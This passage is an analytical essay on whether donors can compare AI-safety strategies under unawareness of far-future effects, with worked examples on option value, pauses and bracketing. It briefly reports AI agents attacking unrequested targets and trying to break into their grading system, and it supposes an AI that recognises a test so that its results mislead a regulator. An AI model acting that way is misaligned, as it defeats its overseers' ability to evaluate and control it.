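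A defender can add that the biases we know about aren't strong enough to suggest a reversal, and that we have no idea of the direction of the others. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing a bias's direction doesn't justify treating it as zero. If the donor has conflicting evidence about how her group finds considerations, she should treat the direction as unsettled.

Extrapolation could go wrong in two ways in this formula. If people collect arguments for a strategy they like and stop looking when they have enough, then the better the known case appears, the more objections they may have missed, and *b* could be below −1. There might also be a fixed penalty however good a strategy looks, for instance because new interventions in complicated systems tend to have bad side effects. With a penalty of 2, a known advantage of 1 and *b* at 0.5, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The donor can give equally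 plausible reasons for thinking that each problem exists and that it doesn't.

She faces the same difficulty with coarse awareness. To value "AI takes over", she might imagine ten different takeovers and average their values. That would work if the ten were typical, but they may not be. Many of her ideas come from novels and films, whose plots need villains, and others come from friends who build AI systems and may picture their successors as kind.

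The method works much better when someone can take a real random sample. Suppose a company picks 1,000 conversations at random from the ten million its chatbot had last month, and reviewers find no serious harm. The company can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the month's conversations contain serious harm that the reviewers would recognise. This estimate covers types of failure that nobody had listed beforehand, because a random sample tends to include them in proportion to how often they occur. Extrapolation therefore works well for measuring the failures of a system already in use. It works less well for predicting what would follow a takeover, because nobody can draw a random sample of those futures.

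### Relying on what worked for past reformers

Brian Tomasik imagines an effective altruist in 1800 who couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons or computers, but might have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom were important. Promoting them may have been close to the best thing he could do, and Tomasik infers that promoting them may still be among the best options today. Beckstead has also looked to past challenges for evidence about broad approaches.

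DiGiovanni thinks this is weak evidence. Over the last two centuries, human welfare depended mainly on social and economic forces and on human biology, and we can explain why peace and reflection helped. But a strategy's effects on the far future may depend on how superintelligent systems settle space, which the altruist of 1800 could safely ignore.

Even the historical record is ambiguous. Nobody knows how the period would have gone otherwise, and DiGiovanni notes that philosophical reflection produced the utopian ideologies of dictators, while stable societies made factory farming possible. If we count farmed animals, it is not obvious that the world got better. Whether the outcome was good also depends on the altruist's goal. If the altruist of 1800 had wanted to save immortal souls, the consequences of modern philosophy would count as a disaster. That goal resembles the donor's in having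 enormous stakes, though it differs in most other ways.

*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) gives the general principle behind this reply, that a heuristic's past success is a reason to use it again only if we have some reason to think the mechanisms behind that success are still operating. For example, people can often trust their gut feelings about someone's character but not about the stock market, as we would expect from what we know of psychology. The reason needn't be a detailed model, but even a forecaster who only looks up how often similar events happened has to decide which events count as similar.

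A supporter of heuristics might answer that our judgements of similarity have also worked well in the past. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that this starts a regress, which has to end in some principle that past success doesn't justify, such as Occam's razor. They are sceptical of using the razor itself to defend extrapolation on the grounds that "success carries over" is a simpler hypothesis than its rivals. They also discuss mathematical results showing that a learner who tries many strategies and keeps the most successful will eventually do about as well as possible. These results assume that the learner can see the outcomes and try again indefinitely, but the donor can't see the far future and may get only one chance before lock-in.

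A decision-maker might still favor strategies with a good historical record, as a wager. If past success is evidence about the far future, she gains by using it, and if it isn't, perhaps all strategies are equally good and she loses nothing. DiGiovanni objects that in the second case the strategies are incomparable, not equally good, so a small bonus for a good historical record won't settle the choice.

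Research might show how far a forecasting method's success in some fields carries over to others. DiGiovanni suggests testing methods in fields where people have discovered crucial considerations at different rates, to see which methods stay accurate as the rate increases. This would give the donor a trend, though she would still have to extrapolate it beyond every field in the study.

For now, past success is the best guide to AI safety goals that resemble older ones. In aviation, people report mistakes more readily when they don't fear punishment. Engineers at AI companies presumably have the same fear, so someone designing a system for reporting AI accidents over the next few years can learn from aviation. The donor has no comparable precedent for choosing the values of an AI system that would control the future.

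### Preferring simple arguments

Long arguments have more places to go wrong. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this point to defend broad improvements such as economic progress and better information. Arguments that depend on a detailed picture of the future fail if one part is mistaken, but he says the general case for these improvements "seems to be much more robust".

As DiGiovanni reconstructs the argument, we can write a strategy's expected value as a sum:

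(one-step effects) + (two-step effects) + (three-step effects) + …

Each effect counts toward the total in proportion to our credence in it, which falls with each step in the argument for expecting it. For example, faster technological growth makes people richer and so happier. It may also make farmed animals suffer more, because richer people eat more meat, but this argument has more steps. If each step has an 80% chance of being right, a one-step effect gets a credence of 0.8 and a five-step effect about 0.33. People can probably find most of the one-step effects with a little thought, so if those dominate the total, people can estimate it well.

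DiGiovanni argues that the one-step effects dominate only if the longer effects roughly average out or our total credence in them is low. He thinks unawareness undermines both conditions, because the first again assumes cancellation and the second is implausible if there are a great many effects we haven't thought of.

It isn't enough for the credence in each effect to fall, because the number of effects may rise. Suppose, for illustration, that all effects are equally large and that each leads to *k* further effects on average, each with a fraction *q* of its credence. Write *x* for *kq*. If the one-step effects add up to 1 in total size, the two-step effects add up to *x*, the three-step effects to *x*², and so on. When *x* is below 1, all the longer effects together come to

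*x* + *x*² + *x*³ + … = *x* / (1 − *x*).

This is less than 1 only if *x* is below 0.5. If *q* is 0.8 and each effect leads to just one further effect, *x* is 0.8 and the longer effects add up to four times the one-step effects. They could still cancel out, but the donor would need a reason to think so.

*Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), by David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen, defends heuristics differently, as a way to decide without explicitly comparing expected values. One motive is to avoid overfitting, which happens when a complicated model follows accidental features of its data so closely that it predicts worse than a simpler one. DiGiovanni replies that the fact that a heuristic recommends an option doesn't in itself explain why that option would have better consequences. Statisticians can show that a simple model predicts better by testing it on data they have set aside, but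 impartial altruists have no such data about the far future.

Toby Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, tries to justify the heuristic without such a test. He assumes in advance that the difference in value between two randomly chosen actions is usually small, about as large as what one individual might gain or lose. On this assumption, weak evidence for a huge effect hardly changes one's estimate.

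Suppose the donor's starting estimate of the difference is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, where 1 is what is at stake in one person's life, and that all the errors follow a normal distribution. The standard formula then divides each new estimate by 1 plus the square of its standard error. If studies of malaria nets give an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.5, her new estimate is 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, so she keeps most of the measured benefit. If a speculative argument about the far future gives an estimate of 1,000 with a standard error of 1,000, her new estimate for that part is 1,000 / (1 + 1,000²), or about 0.001. If the argument had pointed to a harm of 1,000 instead, her new estimate for that part would be about -0.001.

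Crisford allows for small chances of large effects when there is good evidence for them, as with voting in a close election. He admits that his assumption may not describe our evidence, but defends it because it makes good decisions possible. He compares this to a gambler with no memories who has seen 99 red balls from a box of 100 that can only be red or blue. The last ball is almost certainly red if the gambler favours simple patterns, but the chance is still 50% if he gives every arrangement of colours equal probability. Crisford thinks the gambler may as well bet as if simple patterns are more likely, since otherwise his observations are useless.

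The gambler's wager is safe because, on the rival view, red and blue are equally good bets. The donor's wager is riskier because, if far-reaching effects can be large, her preferred strategy might be much worse than the others, and she can't say how likely that is. Someone who already thinks that her choice might affect trillions of people would also need a reason to believe that such effects are tiny. And assuming they are tiny weakens the case for preventing a takeover as much as the case against, so the assumption mainly supports causes like malaria nets over AI safety.

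People disagree about whether well-measured causes escape the problem. In *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a discussion thread from August 2026, one participant argued that giving 10% of one's income to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, is plainly better than taking a nice holiday, because money does more good for someone who has little. The participant could think only of far-fetched ways this could be wrong. Another replied that the recipients might eat more meat, and raised a worry about population growth similar to Mogensen's about bed nets. The first participant also ate meat, and would eat more with a higher income, which weakens the objection about meat but not the one about population. So a short argument is enough to show that giving does more for poor households this year, but not that it has better consequences overall.

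Preventing the theft of a model is an AI safety goal with a similarly short argument. If a company repairs a security hole, thieves have one fewer way to get in. The argument for the donor's takeover research is longer. Researchers have to find a method that works, companies have to adopt it, it has to keep working on more capable systems, it has to prevent a takeover that would otherwise have happened, and the future that follows has to be better. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones do, the whole chain has about a 33% chance, before she counts any side effects.

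### Aiming at near-term lock-in

A donor who can't foresee the year 3000 might still influence it by changing something that happens soon and then lasts. Greaves and MacAskill, Tarsney, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, have written in support of this approach. It assumes that people can foresee how their actions affect an approaching lock-in and can tell which lasting outcomes are better.

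In its favour, the approach doesn't require a forecast of everything in between. If the lock-in will happen by 2035, the donor has to predict only what her money does before then. A small chance of success can also be worth more than a larger chance of an ordinary reform, because a locked-in state lasts much longer. Suppose the reform has a 2% chance of being undone each year, so that it lasts 50 years on average, while the locked-in state has a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year and lasts a million years on average. A 10% chance of achieving the reform is then worth 5 years of its benefits in expectation, while a one-in-100,000 chance of achieving the better locked-in state is worth 10 years of its benefits. DiGiovanni regards the approach as one of the strongest in theory.

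As in his AI control case, his main objection is that the donor can't reliably say how her work changes the probabilities of the lasting outcomes, or how good each would be. He adds that a strategy should "fail gracefully", meaning that an attempt that misses its target shouldn't leave the world in a worse lasting state. For example, a campaign for a pause might lead to a world authority with the power to monitor every large computer. That may be excellent if the authority prevents a takeover and then dissolves, but if a dictator captures it, the campaign has helped to create a different lock-in. The calculation about duration applies to this outcome too, since a bad state can also last a million years.

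DiGiovanni's worry is that our efforts may well have a lasting effect, and we can't tell whether it would be good. Another wager, on the grounds that nothing is lost by trying if the future is too chaotic to influence, therefore doesn't answer it.

Focusing on lock-in shortens the forecast but doesn't make the outcomes easier to value, so the case for it is strongest for people who care about the near-term event itself. Someone who wants the people now alive to survive the next twenty years has good reason to work against an AI takeover that would kill them, as long as the work makes it less likely. That person doesn't have to compare a galaxy run by AI systems with one run by humans, but the donor does because her concern is impartial.

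### Combining several models

Karnofsky has also defended cluster thinking, in which a person consults several models of the world and limits the influence of each according to how likely it is to be missing something important. This differs from putting every model into a single expected value. Suppose the donor has three models, with invented numbers. An economic model favours technical research over the pause campaign by 2, and a political model favours it by 1. A model of space settlement favours the pause campaign by 1,000. If she gives them credences of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the expected advantage of the research is

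0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −98.65.

The most speculative model determines the choice. If we instead give each model a vote in proportion to our credence in it, the research wins by 0.9 to 0.1.

Karnofsky thinks correcting for missing factors will usually bring a person closer to conventional views. He adds that common-sense moral rules, such as the rule that the ends don't justify the means, often lead to good outcomes that nobody expected. That claim is about past success, so relying on it here requires a reason to think the same mechanisms will operate after AI transforms the world.

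DiGiovanni's broader reply is that the same problem comes up again within cluster thinking. Even if the donor can tell that the economic model is less likely to have gaps than the model of space settlement, she still has to decide what the economic model implies about total consequences, and whatever it leaves out may matter most. He rejects only the claim that cluster thinking lets people compare strategies under unawareness, not cluster thinking in general.

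Clifton and DiGiovanni suspect that part of its appeal is that some ways of deciding seem intuitively wrong, such as letting one speculative model outweigh everything else. They object that for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, disliking the choices a decision rule leads to isn't evidence that the rule is mistaken. This objection is weaker if the dislike comes from experience of confident models that failed, but that experience is mostly of failures that people could observe.

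Combining models helps most when their errors are independent. A company deciding how to release a new system might ask a security engineer, a psychologist and someone who handles customer complaints. They are likely to overlook different things, and the company can check their predictions within months. The donor's three models may all come from the same small group of people, who read the same essays and worry about the same dangers. If none of the models includes the decisive consideration, combining them won't reveal it.

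## Learning more and keeping options open

Somebody may find the decisive consideration in ten years, even if nobody can today. The donor could save her money until then, pay for research into which AI strategies work, help build institutions that decide more wisely than today's, or support measures that delay the most dangerous systems. Christiano, Tomasik, Bostrom, and Greaves and MacAskill have all defended some version of this approach, which DiGiovanni calls capacity building. It is appealing because the donor doesn't have to foresee the far future herself and can leave the choice to successors who will know of more outcomes and options.

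The case for waiting is strongest when an action can't be undone. In a constructed example, a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of an AI model, the numbers that make up the trained system. Once other people have copied the weights, the company can't take them back. Publishing gains 3 if misuse is rare and loses 2 if it is common. The two are equally likely, and in a year the company will know which is true. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. Waiting, and then publishing only if misuse is rare, has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, minus any loss from the delay. Before subtracting that loss, keeping the choice open is worth 1, which economists call its option value.

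But waiting can also be irreversible. The donor can save her money this year and spend it next year, unless lock-in comes first and leaves nothing useful to spend it on.

### The value of awareness

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by making her best decision with the information than without it. A donor who learns whether a safety method works gains information, because she already had the question in mind. She gains awareness when she first realises that a race between AI companies could end in a war. In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2016) defines a value of awareness and proves that it and the value of information add up to a constant which, apart from effects of scale, doesn't depend on the options available. The value of information is therefore lower when the value of awareness is higher.

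We can adapt an example from Quiggin (2013), a working paper with the same title. Suppose either an AI takeover or a war is coming, with equal probability. Preparing fully for the danger that comes is worth 2, and preparing fully for the other one is worth nothing.

- If the donor has thought only of a takeover, she prepares for that and gets 2 half the time, or 1 on average.
- If she has thought of both dangers but doesn't know which is coming, she can split her money. Some precautions, such as securing computer networks, help with both, so suppose that the split is worth 1.6 in either case.
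- If she also knows which danger is coming, she gets 2.

Awareness is worth 0.6 here and information 0.4. If no precaution helped with both dangers, the split would be worth only 1, so awareness would add nothing and information would add 1. If a single precaution that took few resources gave almost full protection against both, awareness would be worth almost 1 and information almost nothing. The sum stays at 1 because it is the difference in value between the first case and the last, and neither value depends on how well a split works.

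For any number of possible states, write π_s for the probability of state *s* and y_s for the best result available in it. Quiggin assumes that the agent starts out aware of only one state, which is state *s* with probability π_s. She then benefits only if that state is also the one that occurs, so her expected result is the sum of π_s² × y_s. With full awareness and full information it is the sum of π_s × y_s. The two values therefore add up to

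the sum over all *s* of π_s × (1 − π_s) × y_s.

With three equally likely dangers, and 2 for full preparation against whichever comes, the sum is 4/3.

Quiggin also considers an agent who lumps states together. Suppose the donor thinks only of "a catastrophe" and considers only plans that work equally well against a takeover and a war. She then chooses the even split. She would have chosen the same split if she had told the two dangers apart, so awareness is worth nothing to her. In less symmetrical cases, awareness is worth whatever she loses by considering only plans that work equally well in every state.

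The theorem suggests looking for unlisted dangers when one precaution might cover many of them, and paying for forecasts when precautions compete for the same money. Calculating the value of either, though, requires the full list of states and their probabilities. An observer may have that list, but the donor can work out what awareness was worth only after gaining it.

Information can even lead to worse decisions when an agent is unaware of some possibilities. In the standard theory, free evidence never lowers the expected value of an agent's decision. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that this can fail for an agent whose probabilities are correct for everything he is aware of, because he misunderstands what he can infer from changes in his own awareness. In a simpler hypothetical case, a regulator who has never considered that an AI system might recognise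 a test sees an excellent test result and sends home inspectors he would otherwise have kept.

### Small and large footprints

DiGiovanni distinguishes low-footprint capacity building, which changes little else in the world, from high-footprint capacity building, which changes a lot. Low-footprint strategies include saving money, doing research and sharing it selectively, and getting to know a few influential people with very similar priorities. High-footprint strategies include building a movement, spreading values widely, and gaining influence over how companies develop AI.

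He accepts that low-footprint work could help the donor's successors find better strategies, but thinks even this work might backfire. Other people might follow her example and save money that would have gone to an urgent and very valuable project. Or someone looking for interventions that are robust to unawareness might convince herself that she has found one, and do more harm with it than if she had never looked.

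DiGiovanni argues that these dangers sound trivial because people give intended consequences a special status and imagine that their future selves will carry out their present wishes. The donor can remove some of the dangers, for instance by telling nobody that she is saving. But the main difficulty is that private research and savings do no good until somebody acts on them, and that action will have as large a footprint as any other. Keeping a low profile makes waiting safer, but the eventual choice is no easier to assess.

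The argument for large footprints is that the future will probably go better by the donor's standards if more of the people with power share her values, and this seems to hold however the details turn out. DiGiovanni replies that "how much power our values keep" is itself a coarse description, and that trying to increase it has side effects. For example, helping the United States win an AI race might strengthen liberal democracy but also make a takeover more likely.

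Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded partly to gain influence of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the plan as a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to copy them. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

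Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate. Amodei has better evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices than that the net effect is good, since nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

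### Whether waiting is worth the cost

Suppose, in another constructed example, that waiting a year costs the donor 0.2, because her money does no good in the meantime, and gains her 1 if she finds a better option. She puts the probability of finding one, *p*, anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5. The value of waiting is then

*p* × 1 − 0.2,

which runs from −0.15 to +0.30, so under maximality she can't say whether to wait.

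Waiting would be better throughout the range if any one of three things changed:

- the cost fell below 0.05;
- the gain from a better option rose above 4;
- she found good reason to think that *p* is above 0.2.

People sometimes lose almost nothing by waiting. For example, a donor who would have spent the year deciding anyway loses very little, and she may earn interest. Past cases could help show whether a year of research is likely to improve a plan, if we know how often people with similar questions changed their plans for good reasons after researching for that long.

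The formula leaves out the chance that her opportunity disappears. If there is up to a 10% chance of this, and she would then lose a further 2, the lower end of the range falls to −0.35. A higher gain may not help, because whatever makes a better option worth 4 instead of 1 may also increase what she loses by arriving too late.

It also doesn't specify what "a better option" has to be better than. DiGiovanni points out that an action can be better than doing nothing without being better than what the agent would otherwise have done. Suppose the donor has two probability distributions. If she doesn't search, she will end up supporting a pause, which is worth 3 under the first distribution and −1 under the second. If she does search, she will find a project worth 1 under both. The project beats doing nothing under both distributions, but it is worse than supporting a pause by 2 under the first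 and better by 2 under the second. She therefore has no reason to search, even if searching is free and certain to succeed.

Now suppose the search would instead turn up an improved pause campaign, worth 3.5 under the first distribution and −0.5 under the second. This campaign beats her original plan by 0.5 under both, so she should search if doing so would lose less value than that. This holds even though the campaign is worse than doing nothing under the second distribution. Judging by this example, people looking for robust strategies should compare an action with their current plan, rather than with doing nothing as they usually do.

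The value of a search therefore depends partly on a prediction of what the donor would do without it. If she would otherwise have done nothing, finding the first project would gain 1 under both distributions and would be well worth some effort. DiGiovanni calls his version of the argument an oversimplification and allows that some principle other than expected value might justify the search.

### Exploration as an escape

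Some entrants in the 2026 competition on DiGiovanni's argument think he overlooks exploration. One essay, whose author drafted it with an AI assistant, accepts all his premises and proposes exploration as a third option besides intervening and doing nothing. Exploration would include studying the internal workings of AI systems, running small experiments in closed environments and building early-warning systems. The essay argues that such work risks only the time, money and computing power spent on it and might reveal what people are now unaware of, whereas doing nothing cannot produce new feedback.

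Both claims are too strong. If the donor does nothing, other people will still run experiments and may publish what they find, so her contribution is valuable only for what it adds to their work. Experiments can also escape their environments. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. He says less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Exploration may still be worth its risks, but the donor has to weigh them as she would for any other intervention.

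*The Learning Trap* (2026) makes a more careful case with simulated agents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay, including its argument and code. The software engineer who entered it chose the line of criticism from several the model proposed, reproduced the results and endorsed the argument.

In the first simulation, agents choose repeatedly between ten interventions of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth 0. After each choice they get noisy feedback on the intervention they tried. The essay compares three agents over 300 runs of 500 steps:

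- one with exact probabilities, which earned about 661 on average;
- one with a range of probabilities, which picked at random among the options that no other option beat, and earned about 670;
- one with the same range, which acted only if an intervention looked better than the safe option even in the worst case, and earned exactly 0.

The gap between the first two agents is no larger than the noise. The third agent never acted in any run because its ranges were too wide to justify acting, and they stayed wide because it never acted. The second agent began with eleven permissible options and had fewer than two left on average by step 100.

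In the second simulation, an agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, choosing by a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. The essay treats this as a concession to DiGiovanni, but the result was almost guaranteed because the simulation makes the agent's guess independent of the actions' true values. Someone like Lewis, who thinks intuitions about the far future are slightly better than chance, would reject that assumption.

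The third model is the one meant to defeat DiGiovanni's conclusion. A familiar activity is worth 1 per step. An unfamiliar one is worth 2 per step with probability *p*, and otherwise does a single harm of 50 on first contact, after which the agent goes back to the familiar activity. One try reveals which it is. With *T* steps available, the figures in the essay imply that exploring is better when

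*p* > 51 / (*T* + 51).

The threshold is 0.84 with 10 steps, 0.34 with 100 and 0.09 with 500. With 500 steps, an agent whose range for *p* runs from 0.15 to 0.9 should therefore explore, even under maximality.

DiGiovanni replied that nobody knows *T*, the number of steps. In the model, if *p* is 0.15, exploring gains about 32 with 500 steps but loses about 36 with 50. An agent who can't rule out either horizon can't determine whether to explore, and the time left before AI transforms the world is about that uncertain. He also objected that the model requires discovering all the considerations that determine whether an action is good, which is much harder than discovering some new ones. He added that he had never recommended doing nothing by default.

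The entrant accepted the last point and thought the remaining disagreement was about how much people can learn. He would take bad short-term predictions as evidence for DiGiovanni's view, and asked what could happen tomorrow that would count against that view. The question is reasonable, but the donor can test short-term predictions without learning whether her far-future estimates are accurate.

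The model also assumes that a bad discovery does limited harm. Suppose instead that a bad first contact permanently lowers the value of every step by 2. Exploring then gains *T* with probability *p* and loses 2*T* otherwise, so it is better only if *p* is above 2/3, however long the horizon is. More time helps an explorer who can retreat from mistakes, but not when the mistakes last as long as the benefits would have, which is why lock-in is dangerous.

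### The calls to slow down AI

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to the letter, society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

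A single agent doesn't lose by having an option it can always decline, but this option could do harm because several companies and governments would react to it. Some developers might hurry to finish their most powerful systems before the brake is ready, or take more risks because they trust someone to apply it in time.

That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. He thinks "an extra year or two" before AI systems reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers use it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants companies to use the time to make their operations more reliable, better understand what happens inside models, and test for longer.

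Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 didn't make much sense because there was little to learn from studying the systems of that time, which couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He considers current models a rich source of evidence about what can go wrong. If he is right, we are now more likely to learn something useful while waiting, which strengthens the option-value argument. But much of the evidence he describes concerns known problems, and it is harder to predict whether waiting would also reveal unknown ones.

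People also disagree about how much time is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He points out that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

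The effect on rivals could decide whether the argument holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown lowers the risk of a takeover by 2 to 6 percentage points through better safety work. Suppose it also raises the chance that a less careful developer takes the lead by 5 to 20 points, and that the risk would be 10 to 30 points higher if that happened. The change in who leads then adds 0.5 to 6 points of risk, so the net result could range from a reduction of 5.5 points to an increase of 4. If an agreement limited the extra chance of a less careful leader to 5 points, the added risk would be at most 1.5 points, and the slowdown would reduce the risk by at least 0.5 points.

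Such an agreement is hard to reach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders share the view that no company can risk slowing down alone. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development. A call for cooperation could make a later agreement more difficult if it makes each government more suspicious of the other.

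A slowdown might also entrench whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's answer is to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to in September. According to Mowshowitz, the companies have since let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If the public believes evaluators see more than they do, a slowdown could look safer than it is.

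Anthropic has since begun a small slowdown. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it to improve the next generation. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

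A six-week delay is much shorter than one of a year or two, but it is easy to reverse and could provide evidence about the side effects. Observers can check whether rivals speed up, and Anthropic can check whether its researchers find faults they would otherwise have missed. If rivals don't speed up and the researchers do find such faults, the case for a longer delay becomes stronger for anyone whose main aim is to prevent a takeover in the next few years.

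## Setting aside effects that cannot be assessed

The donor can't tell whether preventing a takeover would make the next million years better or worse, but she knows that a bed net can keep a child from dying of malaria. Perhaps she should base her decision on the effects she can assess and set aside the rest.

Clifton first stated this idea in *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness*. By a reason, he means a consideration that counts in favour of an action, as a drowning child's welfare counts in favour of rescuing the child. Suppose action A is better than action B in the effects a person can assess, and she has no idea how they compare in their other effects. The effects she can assess give her a reason to choose A, and the others give her no reason to choose one over the other, so she should choose A.

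Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, turn this into a formal theory, which they call bracketing. They illustrate it with Mogensen's choice between bed nets and granting a sick child's wish. The nets are worth 10 to one child, and the wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations get −100 if natural resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability of running out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish. If she pays for nets, the population may grow, so suppose the probability *p* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The expected values are

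- for the wish, 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6;
- for the nets, 10 + *p* × (−100) + (1 − *p*) × 50 = 60 − 150*p*, which runs from −60 to 30.

She can't say which is better overall, so maximality permits both. But the comparison is unclear only because of the effects on future generations. If she sets those effects aside, the nets are better by 10 to 1, so bracketing recommends the nets.

(The paper itself starts the range for *p* at 0.3 instead of 0.2. With that figure, the nets could never be better for future generations and might be worse. Future generations would then count clearly against the nets, and bracketing would give no verdict.)

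### Why bracketing differs from cancelling out

Someone who brackets unknown effects leaves their difference unknown and decides without it, whereas assuming that they cancel out sets that difference at zero. In a plainer account of the theory, also titled *Bracketing cluelessness*, Clifton (2025) explains that bracketing is a different theory of what an altruist ought to do, not a rule of thumb for getting a higher expected value.

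Setting an unknown difference at 0 and leaving it out can lead to different choices when new evidence arrives. Suppose the nets are better by 9 in the effects the donor can assess, and a study then gives her weak evidence that they harm future generations by 20. If she had set the unknown difference at 0, it is now −20, and she should switch to the wish. If she had put it anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000, the range is now −1,020 to 980. The difference could still favor either option, so she still leaves it out and buys the nets.

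*The Cluelessness Objection*, an article on utilitarianism.net, argues in similar language that consequences nobody can know are "simply silent", so saving lives has positive expected value. Bracketing doesn't require this stronger conclusion, which is an advantage because the donor may have specific but conflicting evidence about the future.

The philosopher Brian Hedden doubts that unclear effects can be set aside, because two options that are incomparable for one person aren't tied, so a small benefit to someone else needn't make either option better overall. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because they propose that a person for whom the comparison is unclear provides no reason either way. That may be right, but their proposal then rests mainly on the intuition that the donor should buy the nets.

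### Two versions

In bottom-up bracketing, the donor sets aside each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else.

In top-down bracketing, the decision-maker looks for groups whose combined total clearly favours one option or is clearly equal for both. She keeps only the groups that she can't enlarge without losing a clear result. One option ranks above the other if it is better for at least one of these groups and worse for none.

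Both versions recommend the nets in the previous example, but they give different recommendations in a constructed case with three people. The donor has two probability distributions, and the table gives the expected change in each person's welfare if she chooses A instead of doing nothing.

| | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Person 2 | +10 | −12 |
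| Person 3 | −12 | +10 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

Under bottom-up bracketing, she drops persons 2 and 3 and chooses A for the sake of person 1. Under top-down bracketing, the largest group with a clear result is all three people. Their total is −1 under both distributions, so she rejects A.

Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. In their three-person example, bottom-up bracketing selects an option worth 11 in total over one worth 20 in both possible states of the world. The donor turned to bracketing because she couldn't compare totals, so it would be strange for her to ignore totals when she can compare them.

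Bottom-up bracketing can still lead us to choose A even if we use it only when the total is unclear and follow the total otherwise. Suppose a fourth person gets +5 under the first distribution and −5 under the second. The total is now +4 or −6, so its sign is unclear, and the revised rule falls back on person 1 and chooses A again. Top-down bracketing drops the fourth person and still rejects A, because the first three people together lose 1 under both distributions.

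The top-down version also has an odd result, since it can recommend an option for each of two groups but reject it for both together. Suppose option A gives persons 1 and 4 a certain gain of 1. It also has one of two effects on the others: either person 2 gains 10 and person 3 loses 20, or person 2 loses 20 and person 3 gains 10. The top-down version recommends A for persons 1 and 2 considered alone, and likewise for persons 3 and 4. It rejects A for all four together, because the total is −8 in either case. The paper accepts this because the loss to persons 2 and 3 becomes clear only when one adds their results.

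### A defence of the bottom-up version

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), an entry in the competition on DiGiovanni's argument, argues that the authors rejected the wrong version of bracketing. It holds that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Person 1 could object if the donor turned A down. Persons 2 and 3 could not object, because given the donor's beliefs, neither option is clearly better for either of them. Top-down bracketing still lets the effects on them outweigh person 1's objection.

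The essay supports this with an example of infinitely many people, one at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If each person gains 100, there is still exactly one person at every level. Someone who looks only at the overall pattern sees no improvement, although everyone is better off.

That example shows that it can matter who is at which level, but not that the donor should ignore a clear total when there are only three people. If each of her distributions fixes who gains and who loses, then somebody will certainly lose 12 under A, and she just doesn't know who.

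The essay shared second place in the competition, and *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) includes the judges' comments. One judge doubted that the person-by-person argument supports A even in the essay's own example. The judge used the name Twiggy for whoever would end up with 20 if the donor rejected A, and pointed out that A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. The same can be done in the table above. If Twiggy is whoever would lose 12, A is clearly worse for Twiggy and clearly better for whoever gains 10, so no one's effects are set aside. Bottom-up bracketing then adds 1 − 12 + 10 = −1 and rejects A.

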